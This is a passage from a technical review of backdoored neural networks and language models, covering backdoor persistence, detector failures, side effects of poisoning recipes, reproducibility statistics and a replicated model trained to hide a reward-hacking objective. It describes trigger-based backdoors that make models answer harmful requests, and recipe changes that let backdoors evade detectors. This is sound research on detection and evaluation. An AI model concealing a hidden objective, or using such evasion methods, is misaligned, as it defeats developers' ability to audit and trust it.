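If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and clean training accidentally strengthens the backdoor, while opposing gradients weaken it. Under this formula, the backdoor's initial strength and its compatibility with the later training should both matter. Zhan and colleagues measure strength as the negative logarithm of L_b, and compatibility as the part of the clean gradient that lies along G_b.

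| Model | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7B | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30B | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

The 7B model had the strongest backdoor and the least opposition from clean training, and it kept the most of its backdoor. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and gradients in networks of different sizes may not be comparable. A more controlled experiment by Zhan and colleagues supports the point about strength. They made variants of one backdoored model with nearly equal compatibility but different strengths. After the same clean fine-tuning, the weakest kept an ASR of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. The approximation holds only for small steps, so it cannot predict a whole training run.

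ASR does not capture these differences in strength. All three models in the table had an ASR of 100% when their backdoors were planted, but the loss on triggered examples was about four times as high in the 3B model as in the 7B one. The five Llama sleeper agents also started at 100%, and nobody has reported a finer measure of how strong their backdoors were. Differences in strength could explain some of the disagreement among these five models, and between them and Anthropic's.

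## Detectors and defences tested on a few released models

A backdoor detector estimates whether a trained model contains a backdoor, without knowing the trigger. Researchers test detectors on models that they know to be backdoored or clean. Training hundreds of such models takes a lot of compute, so a team often trains them all with one recipe or downloads a released set. If the detector relies on a trait that the training recipe leaves in every backdoored model, it can score perfectly on that set and still miss the same backdoor in a model trained with slightly different settings.

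### A detector that reacted to training time

The detector MNTD (2021) uses a meta-classifier, a network that classifies other networks as clean or backdoored from their outputs. It was trained on the outputs of thousands of small networks, some clean and some backdoored, all given the same inputs.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, reran the published MNTD code on CIFAR-10. With the original settings, which train every test network for four passes over its data, MNTD had an AUC of 0.96 for patch triggers. When they trained the clean test networks for eight passes and kept the backdoored ones at four, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing.

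In a more realistic test, Qiu and colleagues trained 20 clean and 20 backdoored VGG11 networks for 50 passes each, and the detector's AUC was 0.43. When the clean networks trained for 100 passes, the AUC was 0.13, so the detector usually rated a clean network as more suspicious than a backdoored one. With 20 networks in each group, 0.43 is within the range expected by chance around 0.50, but 0.13 is not. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the detector gives higher scores to more fully trained networks. In MNTD's own collection, the networks had barely trained on the normal task, but the backdoored ones had already learned the trigger, so they looked more fully trained than the clean ones.

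### Neural Cleanse and ABS under ordinary settings

Qiu and colleagues also tested two detectors from 2019. Neural Cleanse, which did not flag the full WaNet model, looks for a class with an unusually small patch. If s is the list of patch sizes, one for each class, the detector computes an anomaly index:

$$\text{AI}=\frac{|\min(s)-\operatorname{med}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\operatorname{med}\big(|s-\operatorname{med}(s)|\big)}$$

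Here med is the median, and Neural Cleanse flags a model as backdoored when the index is above 2. With only two classes, the median lies halfway between the two sizes, at the same distance d from each. The index is then d/(1.4826 d), or 0.67, whatever the sizes are, so Neural Cleanse never flags a two-class model.

Neural Cleanse was also unreliable on deep networks. Qiu and colleagues trained one clean and one backdoored model for each of four large architectures on both CIFAR-10 and a German traffic sign dataset. Every backdoor used a small fixed patch, the kind of trigger Neural Cleanse is meant to find, and had an ASR above 99%. The detector classified both models correctly in only one of the eight pairs. It flagged both models in two pairs and neither in the other five.

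ABS changes the activity of one neuron at a time and looks for neurons that strongly favour one class. It then builds a trigger from each suspicious neuron and flags the model if any of these triggers works on more than 88% of clean images. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, ABS caught backdoors when half of the training images were poisoned but missed them when 11% were. The backdoors it missed still had an ASR over 99%, but the models containing them scored close to clean models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a high poisoning rate concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons, while a lower rate spreads it over many.

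The original ABS paper lists poisoning rates of 1%, 9% and 50% but gives only one detection score, at or near 100%. Qiu and colleagues could not tell which rate it belonged to, and in their rerun only the highest rate produced a score that high.

### Gentler and harsher training than the default

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, varied the training recipe on purpose. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa-Base, a language model from 2019, while fine-tuning it to sort film-review sentences by sentiment (the SST-2 dataset) or to recognise hate speech (HSOL). The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained models at three intensities:

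| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | When training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (default) | 3% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | When ASR reaches 70% |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | When ASR reaches 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | After 200 passes |

Clean accuracy differed by at most two points between the three versions of any backdoor, so ordinary testing would not tell them apart.

Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion. For each possible target class, they search for a text t that makes the model M give the wrong answer on clean examples, by minimising

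$$\mathcal{L}(t)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y):\,y\neq y_{\text{target}}}\big[\text{CrossEntropy}\big(M(x\oplus t),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)\big]$$

where x ⊕ t is the example with t attached. If the search finds a text with a very low loss, the detector concludes that the model has a backdoor. The third detector is a meta-classifier that works on summary statistics of each layer's weights, such as the median and the standard deviation.

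In an earlier version of the paper, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), all three detectors did reasonably well on a standard test of 140 sentiment models from the TrojAI detection competition, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models, and DBS and the meta-classifier each caught 69%.

On the new models, conservative and aggressive training both made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. The most extreme case was on the hate-speech data, where the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. Some of the other six combinations had little room for a drop, since PICCOLO found almost none of the moderately trained backdoors on SST-2. These rates count only backdoored models and leave out false alarms, so a detector that flagged every model would score 100%.

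Yan and colleagues explain the misses with a case study of one sentence trigger. The loss at the true trigger was about 0.6 in the moderately trained model and about 5.0 in the conservatively trained one, so even a search that finds the trigger would probably not identify it. In the aggressively trained model, the exact trigger works but similar texts have almost no effect, so the search has no slope to follow.

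The meta-classifier failed because aggressive training moves the weights much further than they moved in the models it was trained on. Yan and colleagues trained it on 100 models with the usual TrojAI settings, a learning rate between 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵ and a poisoning rate between 1% and 10%. The conservative recipe uses half the lowest value in each range. They suggest that adding models trained at other intensities to its training set might help, but they did not test this.

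Backdoor detection in image models has a similar weakness. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, researchers planted patch backdoors in CIFAR-10 models by using a lower learning rate for poisoned images than for clean ones. When the poisoned images' rate was one hundredth of the clean rate, the detector Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored models.

### Traces of LoRA and of full fine-tuning

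The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning affects how long a backdoor persists, and also what a detector can find in the weights. A LoRA add-on changes a weight matrix W to

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a fixed scale. With r = 8, the change has at most eight independent directions, however large W is. Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight separately and spread its change over many more directions. Methods that look for the strongest directions of change might therefore find a LoRA backdoor easier to read.

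Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this on the public language model Qwen3.5-4B. They planted a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains the word "BadMagic", once with rank-8 LoRA and once by full fine-tuning. They compared each backdoored model with the base model in several ways. The weight-based methods take the four strongest directions of change in each matrix that adds to the model's internal state and translate them into words. The best of these methods, the J++-lens version, first estimates how each direction would affect the model's final output. An activation-based method compares the two models' internal states on ordinary text.

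Each method ranks 72,558 words. Since no single word describes compliance, Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for refusal words, such as "illegal" and "harmful", which the backdoor suppresses. They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with refusals as the answers to all harmful requests.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered with the trigger | 95% | 73% |
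| Harmful requests answered without it | 0% | 5% |
| Best rank of a refusal word, plain weight difference | 11 | 14 |
| Best rank, weight difference with the J++-lens | 7 | 1 |
| Best rank, activation difference | 1,540 | 6,568 |
| Rank of the trigger when each word is tried in prompts | 2 | 1,196 |

The best weight-based method ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored LoRA model, but it ranked refusal words just as high for the LoRA control, which has no backdoor. It had detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, and no method could distinguish the backdoored LoRA model from its control. With full fine-tuning, refusal words ranked only slightly higher for the backdoored model than for its control. Comparing the suspect model only with the base model would have made the LoRA result look like a success.

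The table does not isolate the effect of LoRA, because the LoRA recipe also used a learning rate 20 times as high and five passes instead of three, and its backdoor was weaker. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model once and did not measure how the ranks vary between seeds. They advise readers to treat differences of a few ranks as ties.

Two models that behave identically can get very different detection results. Petrowitsch and colleagues took a model with a backdoor that makes it talk about whales, and shuffled and rescaled its hidden units so that its outputs stayed exactly the same. The rank of the top whale word fell from 28 to 2,032 with the plain weight difference and from 1 to 101 with the J++-lens version. Ranks from methods that compare activations or outputs did not change. An attacker can evade these methods by retraining the model instead. When Petrowitsch and colleagues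 retrained the whale backdoor with a penalty on whale words in prompts without the trigger, the rank from comparing outputs fell from 1 to 8,582, while the J++-lens version still ranked a whale word first.

Lelle's weight detector worked on one size of model but nearly failed on a larger one, another case of a weight trace that did not carry over.

### Side effects of common recipes

A detector can also pick up damage that the recipe does to the model. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 800 backdoored language models from six public base models of the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, and trained a clean control for each configuration. Each backdoor makes the model answer harmful requests, call unsafe prompts safe, or write negatively, either in general or about one person. For most of the backdoored models, 10% of the training examples were poisoned.

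The table shows the backdoor against refusals. It lists the strongest version for each model, so a typical version would be weaker.

| Base model | Harmful requests answered without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 22% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 82% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45% | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 40% |

The Gemma model answered almost half of the harmful requests without any trigger, which a developer would notice before release. Hughes and colleagues also replaced the trigger with random words on Llama-3.1-8B, and half of those words got the model to answer at least 53% of harmful requests. When they trained this model with phrases for Joe Biden as the trigger, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time.

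Average accuracy on four general tests stayed within about 2.5 points of the clean controls. Accuracy on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids common falsehoods, moved by up to 10 points, falling for the backdoors against refusals and rising for those that steer sentiment. In a blog post accompanying the paper, Hughes, Xing and colleagues write that simple recipes "often fry the models in ways that would make them undeployable".

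These side effects make good detection scores on the collection hard to interpret. Hughes and colleagues suggest monitoring TruthfulQA scores as a defence. This might work for these models, but it would fail against an attacker whose recipe leaves those scores unchanged.

Finding the trigger was harder. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random words from each model's vocabulary, plus the true trigger, and ranked them by ASR. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. A real defender could not be sure the trigger was on the list. Methods that build a trigger by following the model's gradients never found the true one. They instead produced general-purpose jailbreaks, texts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

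Hughes and colleagues also tried to plant backdoors without side effects by penalising any change in the model's behaviour on clean prompts. This worked for some sentiment backdoors in the smaller models. For the backdoors against refusals, the average ASR was only about 9%, compared with about 39% for similar models without the penalty. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way cut its accuracy on some general tests to half or less and left the ASR near zero. The side effects are not always easy to avoid, at least with this method.

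### Rerunning training to catch a backdoor

Retraining can also serve as a defence. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, a client has several cloud providers rerun part of a training job to catch a provider that plants a backdoor. This would not help if the client's own data were poisoned, because every honest provider would then train the same backdoor into its model.

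Suppose the client uses 16 servers and assumes that at least 8 are honest. All 16 start from the same partly trained weights and train for 2,000 steps, about five passes over CIFAR-10. The client then measures the distance between each of the 120 pairs of models. Honest servers follow the same instructions, so their models differ only through data order, augmentation and rounding, and the 28 distances among any 8 honest models should be similar. The client does not know which models are honest, so it sorts all 120 distances and takes the 28 consecutive values with the smallest variance as its estimate of the ordinary difference between runs.

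The client judges a server by its 15 distances to the other servers. An honest server has 7 honest partners, so 7 of its distances should be distributed like the group of 28. The client checks this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at a 1% significance level.

In 15 repetitions with 16 servers each, the method classified 239 of 240 servers correctly and wrongly accused one honest server. Half of the servers were honest, so a well-calibrated test at the 1% level would make about one such error.

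The method works only if honest runs stay close together. When the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold, the distances between honest models spread out so much that the client could no longer identify the honest group. When the rerun part of training started from random weights, accuracy fell to 74%. The researchers consider this a minor problem because later training tends to erase a backdoor planted so early.

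The client could compare weights directly, but a dishonest server can train with a very low learning rate, so that its weights stay close to the starting point and its distances overlap with the honest ones. The method therefore compares behaviour by default, hiding parts of some reference images and recording how each model's predictions change. So far, this works only for classifiers.

Checking one of the 45 parts of a CIFAR-10 training job takes about a third as much computation as a full training run with 16 servers. This check would catch a server that cheats in only one randomly chosen part about one time in 45. The standard version also needs about six honest servers, and the dishonest ones must not all use the same backdoor.

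### The case for shared checkpoints

Testing every detector only on newly trained models would take a lot of computing. Yan and colleagues note that a detection benchmark needs hundreds of clean and poisoned models, and that limited storage and computing power kept them from testing larger models and more kinds of attack. Training the 4,096 networks for MNTD took 14 hours, although each was small and trained for only 12 seconds. By contrast, anyone can download the ToxScreen models and run a new detector on the smaller ones with modest hardware.

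Testing detectors on the same released models also makes comparisons fair. If two teams each train their own backdoored models, a difference between their detectors' scores could come from the detectors, the training recipes or chance. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that researchers had used different models and measures to evaluate methods for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base, so the published numbers were not comparable. When they tested the methods on the same models, simply comparing output probabilities ranked a whale word first for both whale backdoors, matching or beating every more elaborate method. They have released their five backdoored models and the training data.

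The ranking of detectors can still depend on how the released models were trained. In tests by Yan and colleagues, conservative training was better at evading PICCOLO, and aggressive training was better at evading DBS and the meta-classifier. A collection of only conservatively trained models could therefore make PICCOLO look worse than DBS, and a collection of only aggressively trained models could make it look better.

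## What a reproduction study should report

When a team retrains a model and gets a different ASR from the released checkpoint, the cause could be the dose, the clean data, the network, the optimiser, the test set or chance. A reader can tell these causes apart only if the study reports each of them.

### The list and its reasons

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The attacker the study assumes | An attacker who ships a finished model needs one good run, while an attacker who plants data needs most runs to work |
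| What the team reused and what it rebuilt (weights, code, poisoned data) | Reused code carries its mistakes along, and rebuilt code may add new ones |
| The base model and where its weights came from | Poison made for one network often fails on another |
| The full recipe, including optimiser, batch size, augmentation and stopping rule | On Gemma, one attack reached 88–98% with AdamW and 0% with plain SGD |
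| The clean data, and how it mixes with the poison | The same 5,000 poisoned lists gave 0% alone and 72% with 100,000 clean lists |
| Every run, including failures | Leaving out one weak Llama adapter would raise a mean ASR from 72% to 93% |
| The result for each seed, and what the seed controls | The same mean can describe steady runs or a mix of successes and failures |
| ASR at several poison counts | A single count may lie in the transition zone |
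| The size of the test set, with intervals | A perfect score on 60 prompts is compatible with a true ASR of 94% |
| Clean accuracy, and how often the behaviour appears without the trigger | A model that misbehaves on every input also has a high ASR |
| Every departure from the original | Each one is a possible explanation for a different result |

The training recipe usually fits in one short table. Lelle lists the optimiser, learning rate and schedule, warm-up, weight decay, batch size and number of steps, along with the prompt format and how the adapter generates answers. Lelle also says that the starting weights are a compressed copy of Qwen 2.5 1.5B from another publisher. A team that downloaded the uncompressed model would start from slightly different weights.

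The rate without the trigger matters most when a backdoor is weak. With 15 poisoned examples, Lelle's adapters missed 31% of the injection prompts that carried the trigger. They missed 8% of the same prompts without it, so the trigger accounts for about 23 percentage points.

Plotting attack success against the number of poisoned examples shows whether an attack has failed or only needs a different number of them. A team that tested Lelle's 1.5B and 7B models only at 10 poisoned examples would have measured 2% success on the small one and 85% on the large one, and might have concluded that the attack works only on large models.

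Other studies could copy the format of the tables in *CSO-LLM* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in language models. The tables give ASR and clean accuracy as a mean and standard deviation over ten seeds, and include a row for models without a backdoor. On one dataset, the clean Qwen3-0.6B models had a mean accuracy of 93.69% and a standard deviation of 0.57 points. A backdoored model at 93% would be within the ordinary range, which a comparison with a single clean model could not have shown. Reporting all ten results separately would be even more useful.

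### Treating the released checkpoint as one draw

A released checkpoint is one of many models that its recipe could have produced. To judge whether it is typical of n new models trained with the same recipe, a team needs to know how far an ordinary run can fall from their average.

Let x̄ be the mean ASR of the new models and s their standard deviation. If the released model is an ordinary run, its ASR varies around the recipe's true mean with some variance σ². The mean x̄ varies around the same value with variance σ²/n, so the difference between the two has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). The team does not know σ and has to use s, so the multiplier t comes from the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. An ordinary released model should fall in this interval 95% of the time:

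$$\bar{x}\pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

This is a prediction interval, which gives the range in which a new result should fall. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) contrasts it with a confidence interval, which describes uncertainty about an average. Judging a single checkpoint by a confidence interval would make ordinary checkpoints look suspicious. If a team trained 20 models with a standard deviation of 20.9 points, the confidence interval for the mean would extend about 10 points each way, and about two in three ordinary checkpoints would fall outside it. The prediction interval would extend 45 points each way.

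Lelle's results illustrate how wide prediction intervals are in practice. With 20 poisoned examples, the three adapters had a reported standard deviation of 17.1 points, or 20.9 after the correction for small samples. With 23 examples, it was 2.4 points, or 2.9 corrected. The table gives the half-width of the interval in points. The rows for more than three runs assume the same spread.

| New runs n | t√(1 + 1/n) | 20 examples, s = 17.1 | 20 examples, s = 20.9 | 23 examples, s = 2.4 | 23 examples, s = 2.9 |
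|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.97 | 85 | 104 | 12 | 14 |
| 5 | 3.04 | 52 | 64 | 7 | 9 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 41 | 50 | 6 | 7 |
| 20 | 2.14 | 37 | 45 | 5 | 6 |
| Very many | 1.96 | 34 | 41 | 5 | 6 |

With 20 examples and three runs, the interval is 73% plus or minus 85 points, which includes every possible ASR, so the test cannot rule out any released checkpoint. Ten runs would rule out released checkpoints with an ASR below about 32%, or 23% with the corrected figure. With 23 examples, three runs are enough to rule out a checkpoint with an ASR of 60%, since the interval starts at about 80% (77% corrected).

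The test often fails to detect that a team published its best run. With 20 examples, the upper limit stays above 100% however many models the second team trains, so a released checkpoint with a perfect score always passes. Even if scores could exceed 100% and the recipe's mean and spread were known exactly, the best of five runs would exceed the upper limit only about 12% of the time. A team that publishes a checkpoint therefore still needs to report how many models it trained.

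A simple threshold, such as calling an attack reproduced if ASR exceeds 90% in both studies, can reject a faithful reproduction. If a recipe's runs average 73% with a wide spread, two runs of that same recipe would usually fail the test. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* criticises a similar rule in other sciences, which counts a result as replicated if both studies agree on statistical significance, because the expected rate of agreement depends on the power of both studies.

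Applying the interval to many results is more informative than applying it to one. *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science* (2015) describes such a test on 92 pairs of psychology studies, with each interval computed from the original study. Two replications were above their intervals and 20 were below, whereas chance alone would put two or three on each side. The paper cites the 72 results in or above the intervals as a reason for optimism. The imbalance would also be expected if journals had favoured inflated results, though differences in people and methods could contribute. If a team tested 40 released backdoored models this way, about two should miss by chance, and an excess of released models above their intervals would suggest selection.

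### Rates near 0% and 100%

An ASR must lie between 0% and 100%, but the formula does not enforce these limits. For 23 poisoned examples, it gives an upper limit of 104%. A worse problem arises when all the new runs score 100%. Then s is zero, the interval has no width, and a released checkpoint that misses one prompt out of 60 counts as an outlier.

The usual standard error for the test prompts also becomes zero when the ASR is 100%. An exact binomial method avoids this by asking how low the true ASR could be before a perfect score became too unlikely. For 60 successes out of 60, the lower end p of the 95% interval solves

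$$p^{60}=0.025,\qquad p=0.025^{1/60}\approx 0.94$$

So the true ASR could be as low as 94%. With 1,000 prompts, the lower end of the interval would be 99.6%. The interval covers only the variation from the choice of test prompts for one model, and doesn't measure how much the ASR would vary between training runs.

A bootstrap can account for variation across both training runs and test prompts. The team draws runs with replacement, draws test prompts with replacement for each chosen run, and computes the mean. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these means form an interval that stays between 0% and 100%. The method needs a reasonable number of runs, because three runs can be combined in only ten different ways and resampling can't add runs with more extreme results than those the team observed.

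The simplest safe prediction is the range from the lowest to the highest new run. If all the runs come from the same recipe, the next one falls in that range with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), ignoring ties. This is 50% for three runs and 82% for ten, and it takes 39 runs to reach 95%. The normal formula reaches 95% with fewer runs because it assumes the results are normally distributed, an assumption that is weakest in the tails.

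### What BackdoorBench standardises and shares

BackdoorBench supplies much of what this kind of comparison needs. In the original 2022 version, Wu and colleagues ran eight attacks, each with no defence and against nine defences, at five poisoning rates on four image datasets and five networks, for a total of 8,000 results. A single public codebase covers every step from poisoning the data to scoring the finished model.

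Wu, Chen and colleagues list the settings for each method in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*. They use the values recommended in the original paper. If it recommends none, they search for values that give results comparable to the published ones in the same setting, then keep those values everywhere else. This is a sensible way to make comparisons fair, but it means that agreement with a published result in the setting used for the search is not independent evidence for that result.

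They fixed the seed at 0 for all 8,000 evaluations so that others could obtain the same numbers. Each number is therefore the result of a single run. They repeated one set of experiments with five seeds, measuring how ASR changes with the poisoning rate for one network on CIFAR-10. Most standard deviations were small, but two defences, ABL and Neural Cleanse, gave unstable results. ABL tries to pick out the poisoned images early in training, and its accuracy at this varied a lot when there were few of them. Neural Cleanse has to detect the backdoor before it can remove it. It detected the backdoor with some seeds and not with others, so ASR either dropped sharply or stayed high, and the mean of the five runs may not be close to the result of any single run.

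For the expanded version, Wu and colleagues implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences and reported 11,492 results. They also opened a "model zoo", where anyone can choose a dataset, network, attack, defence and poisoning rate and download the poisoned data and trained checkpoint. They say attack performance often fluctuates considerably when they repeat an attack, and link this to the random choice of which images to poison. When they compared four ways of choosing the images, the method mattered at a poisoning rate of 1% but made little difference at 10%.

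The benchmark reports its main results without the number of seeds or any measure of spread. It also excludes methods whose results vary between runs with identical settings, on the grounds that they are hard to reproduce. It may therefore make backdoor methods look more consistent than they are.

It is also unclear whether the original benchmark used augmentation. The original paper excludes it. The expanded paper describes basic training without extra tricks, but explains that networks learn a small patch slowly because it does not withstand augmentation during training. A second team would need to check the code, since augmentation cut one attack's ASR in another benchmark from 86% to 1%. The starting weights also varied. The five main networks in the original benchmark were trained from random weights, but a transformer in the supplement started from weights trained on ImageNet. Every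 attack that Wu and colleagues tried on that transformer had a very high ASR, whereas two attacks were weak on the transformer that Tajalli and colleagues trained from random weights. The starting weights could explain this difference, but so could the dose, which was 10% in one study and 5% in the other.

The model zoo would be a good place to apply the prediction-interval test, since it offers the checkpoints, data and code together. Repeating all 8,000 original evaluations with four more seeds would require 32,000 new ones. Those 8,000 evaluations came from 800 attacked models, so repeating only the attacks with four more seeds would require 3,200 training runs.

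### When a lower ASR is not a repair

A reproduction study should report how it defines success as carefully as it reports the number of runs. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on comparisons of unlike quantities or on measurements with low validity. They write about red teaming, in which people attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, but the problem also affects tests of whether a defence has removed a backdoor.

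A researcher demonstrated this in 2026 by repeating two published backdoor removal methods on the language models Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The trigger, "Current Year: 2024", made the models answer every request with one fixed apology. One method switches off the attention heads (small components of the network) that contribute most to the backdoor. The other subtracts a "backdoor vector" from the model's internal state at one layer. As in the original work, ASR counted only answers that contained the exact apology.

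Switching off 32 heads in the Llama model lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to 65% on new prompts. Many of the remaining answers were apologies worded slightly differently, such as "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". When the researcher counted every refusal, the attack still succeeded about 99% of the time. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 brought the model's ASR below 5%, but a different fixed apology made up 69.5% of its answers.

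The researcher then measured how often the model gave a good answer, compared with how often it would normally do so:

$$\text{behavioural ASR}=1-\frac{\text{share of good answers after removal}}{\text{expected share of good answers}}$$

With the best choice of layer, the Llama model gave good answers to 30.47% of triggered prompts, compared with a normal rate of 65.63%, so its behavioural ASR was 54%. By this measure the vector removed about 46% of the backdoor's effect, compared with 95% by exact match. For the Qwen model, the figures were 28% and 75%. The best layer also depended on the measure. In the Llama model, subtracting the vector at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers as subtracting it at layer 20, which had the lowest exact-match ASR.

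The new measure depends on a judge, a language model that sorts the answers into categories. The researcher labelled 280 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 256 (91%). The researcher then rechecked the 24 disagreements and attributed 13 to the judge and 11 to human error. A study that uses such a judge should publish the judge's prompt and its rate of agreement with human labels, because a second team with another judge could get a different attack success rate from identical answers.

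For image classifiers, robust accuracy does a similar job. The expanded BackdoorBench includes a score based on it, the robust improvement rate:

$$\text{RIR}=\frac{\max(0,\ \text{gain in robust accuracy})-\max(0,\ \text{loss of clean accuracy})+1}{2}$$

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. A defence that replaces the attacker's label with another wrong label scores at most 0.5, no matter how much it lowers ASR.

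### What a study can test when training is expensive

Not every team has enough compute to train a large model ten times. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, planted backdoors in CLIP, a kind of model that learns to match images with captions. Training one model took about 100 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on 3 million captioned images and about 600 on 15 million. For their main backdoor experiment, they trained 32 models at each of three poisoning rates, which took almost 10,000 GPU-hours in total.

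They write that reproducing the work is easy in principle because it needs only public training code and a slightly altered dataset, but that computation is the obstacle. They had already varied the poisoning rate, the patch, the model size and the amount of data, so they see no need for others to repeat those experiments. Later studies could train a few models under the best settings.

This is a reasonable argument about how to use 10,000 GPU-hours, and it is stronger because they trained so many models themselves. But training a few models under the best settings tests the attack only where it works best. The weaker settings matter for judging an attacker who can only plant data.

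Carlini and Terzis also had to economise, and their methods suggest what a small study can do. For the follow-up experiments they trained eight models per setting and replaced ASR with a score that varies less between runs. The score uses the fact that a backdoor makes the model represent any two patched images as similar:

$$z=\frac{\text{mean similarity of patched pairs}-\text{mean similarity of ordinary pairs}}{\text{standard deviation of similarity between ordinary pairs}}$$

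The definition printed in their paper divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation, but their results fit the version above. They describe a rise in similarity from about 0.1 to 0.78 as five standard deviations, while dividing by the variance would give about 37. A team that followed the printed definition would get scores several times too high and might look for the error in its own training. This is a good reason to release the evaluation code as well as the training code.

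They could also train on less data. With 300 poisoned images, the attack worked about equally well whether the dataset had 50,000 images or 3 million. If compute is proportional to the number of images, a run on 50,000 takes under two GPU-hours, and a team could train 20 seeds with less compute than one full model needs. But with 75 poisoned images, the attack weakened once the dataset had more than a million images, and a small experiment would miss that.

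Shrinking the model to save computation is riskier. A model with 1 million weights never learned the backdoor. With 5 million weights, the score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3. With 30 million, it was between 5.1 and 5.9 in every run. A replication with 5 million weights would have been much harder to interpret.

Publishing these ranges, along with the result of every run, also reduces the computation that later teams need to check a compute-intensive study. When the original study reports the spread over many runs, a second team can compute the prediction interval from those runs and train a single new model. The multiplier is 2.5 with eight original runs, compared with 5.0 with three new ones. A new 30-million-weight model with a score of 0.3 would be strong evidence that something in the recipe had changed.

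### Releasing weights together with data

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that supports both kinds of test. Anthropic had earlier trained a model with a hidden objective. The model exploited known biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and concealed that it was doing so. No trigger sets off this behavior, so it is not a backdoor, but it raises the same difficulty for outsiders. Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama-3.3-70B and published the weights and the training data.

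Sheshadri and colleagues also state where their recipe departs from the original. They trained on the same synthetic documents about reward-model biases, but left out the tag that the original team put in front of each document. For the next stage, the original team combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Sheshadri and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another, because open-source support for reinforcement learning was limited. They also tried supervised fine-tuning alone, but the resulting model exploited fewer of the biases they had held back from training.

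Sheshadri and colleagues did not reproduce one of the original team's findings. The original team sometimes got the model to reveal its objective by having it write the user's side of a conversation (1.2% of samples) or continue a text about an AI assistant (11.4%). Sheshadri and colleagues tried each technique 100 times on their finished model and got rates near zero.

If the first technique's true success rate were still 1.2%, 100 samples would contain no success about 30% of the time, so it may work as well as before. If the second technique's rate were still 11.4%, fewer than three successes in 100 samples would occur less than once in 1,000 tests, so its drop is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

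The drop could have come from any of the listed departures, the different base model, or random variation in a single training run. With the weights alone, another team could only measure the rates more precisely. Because the training data are also public, the team can restore the original choices one at a time or repeat the same training recipe with a new seed.
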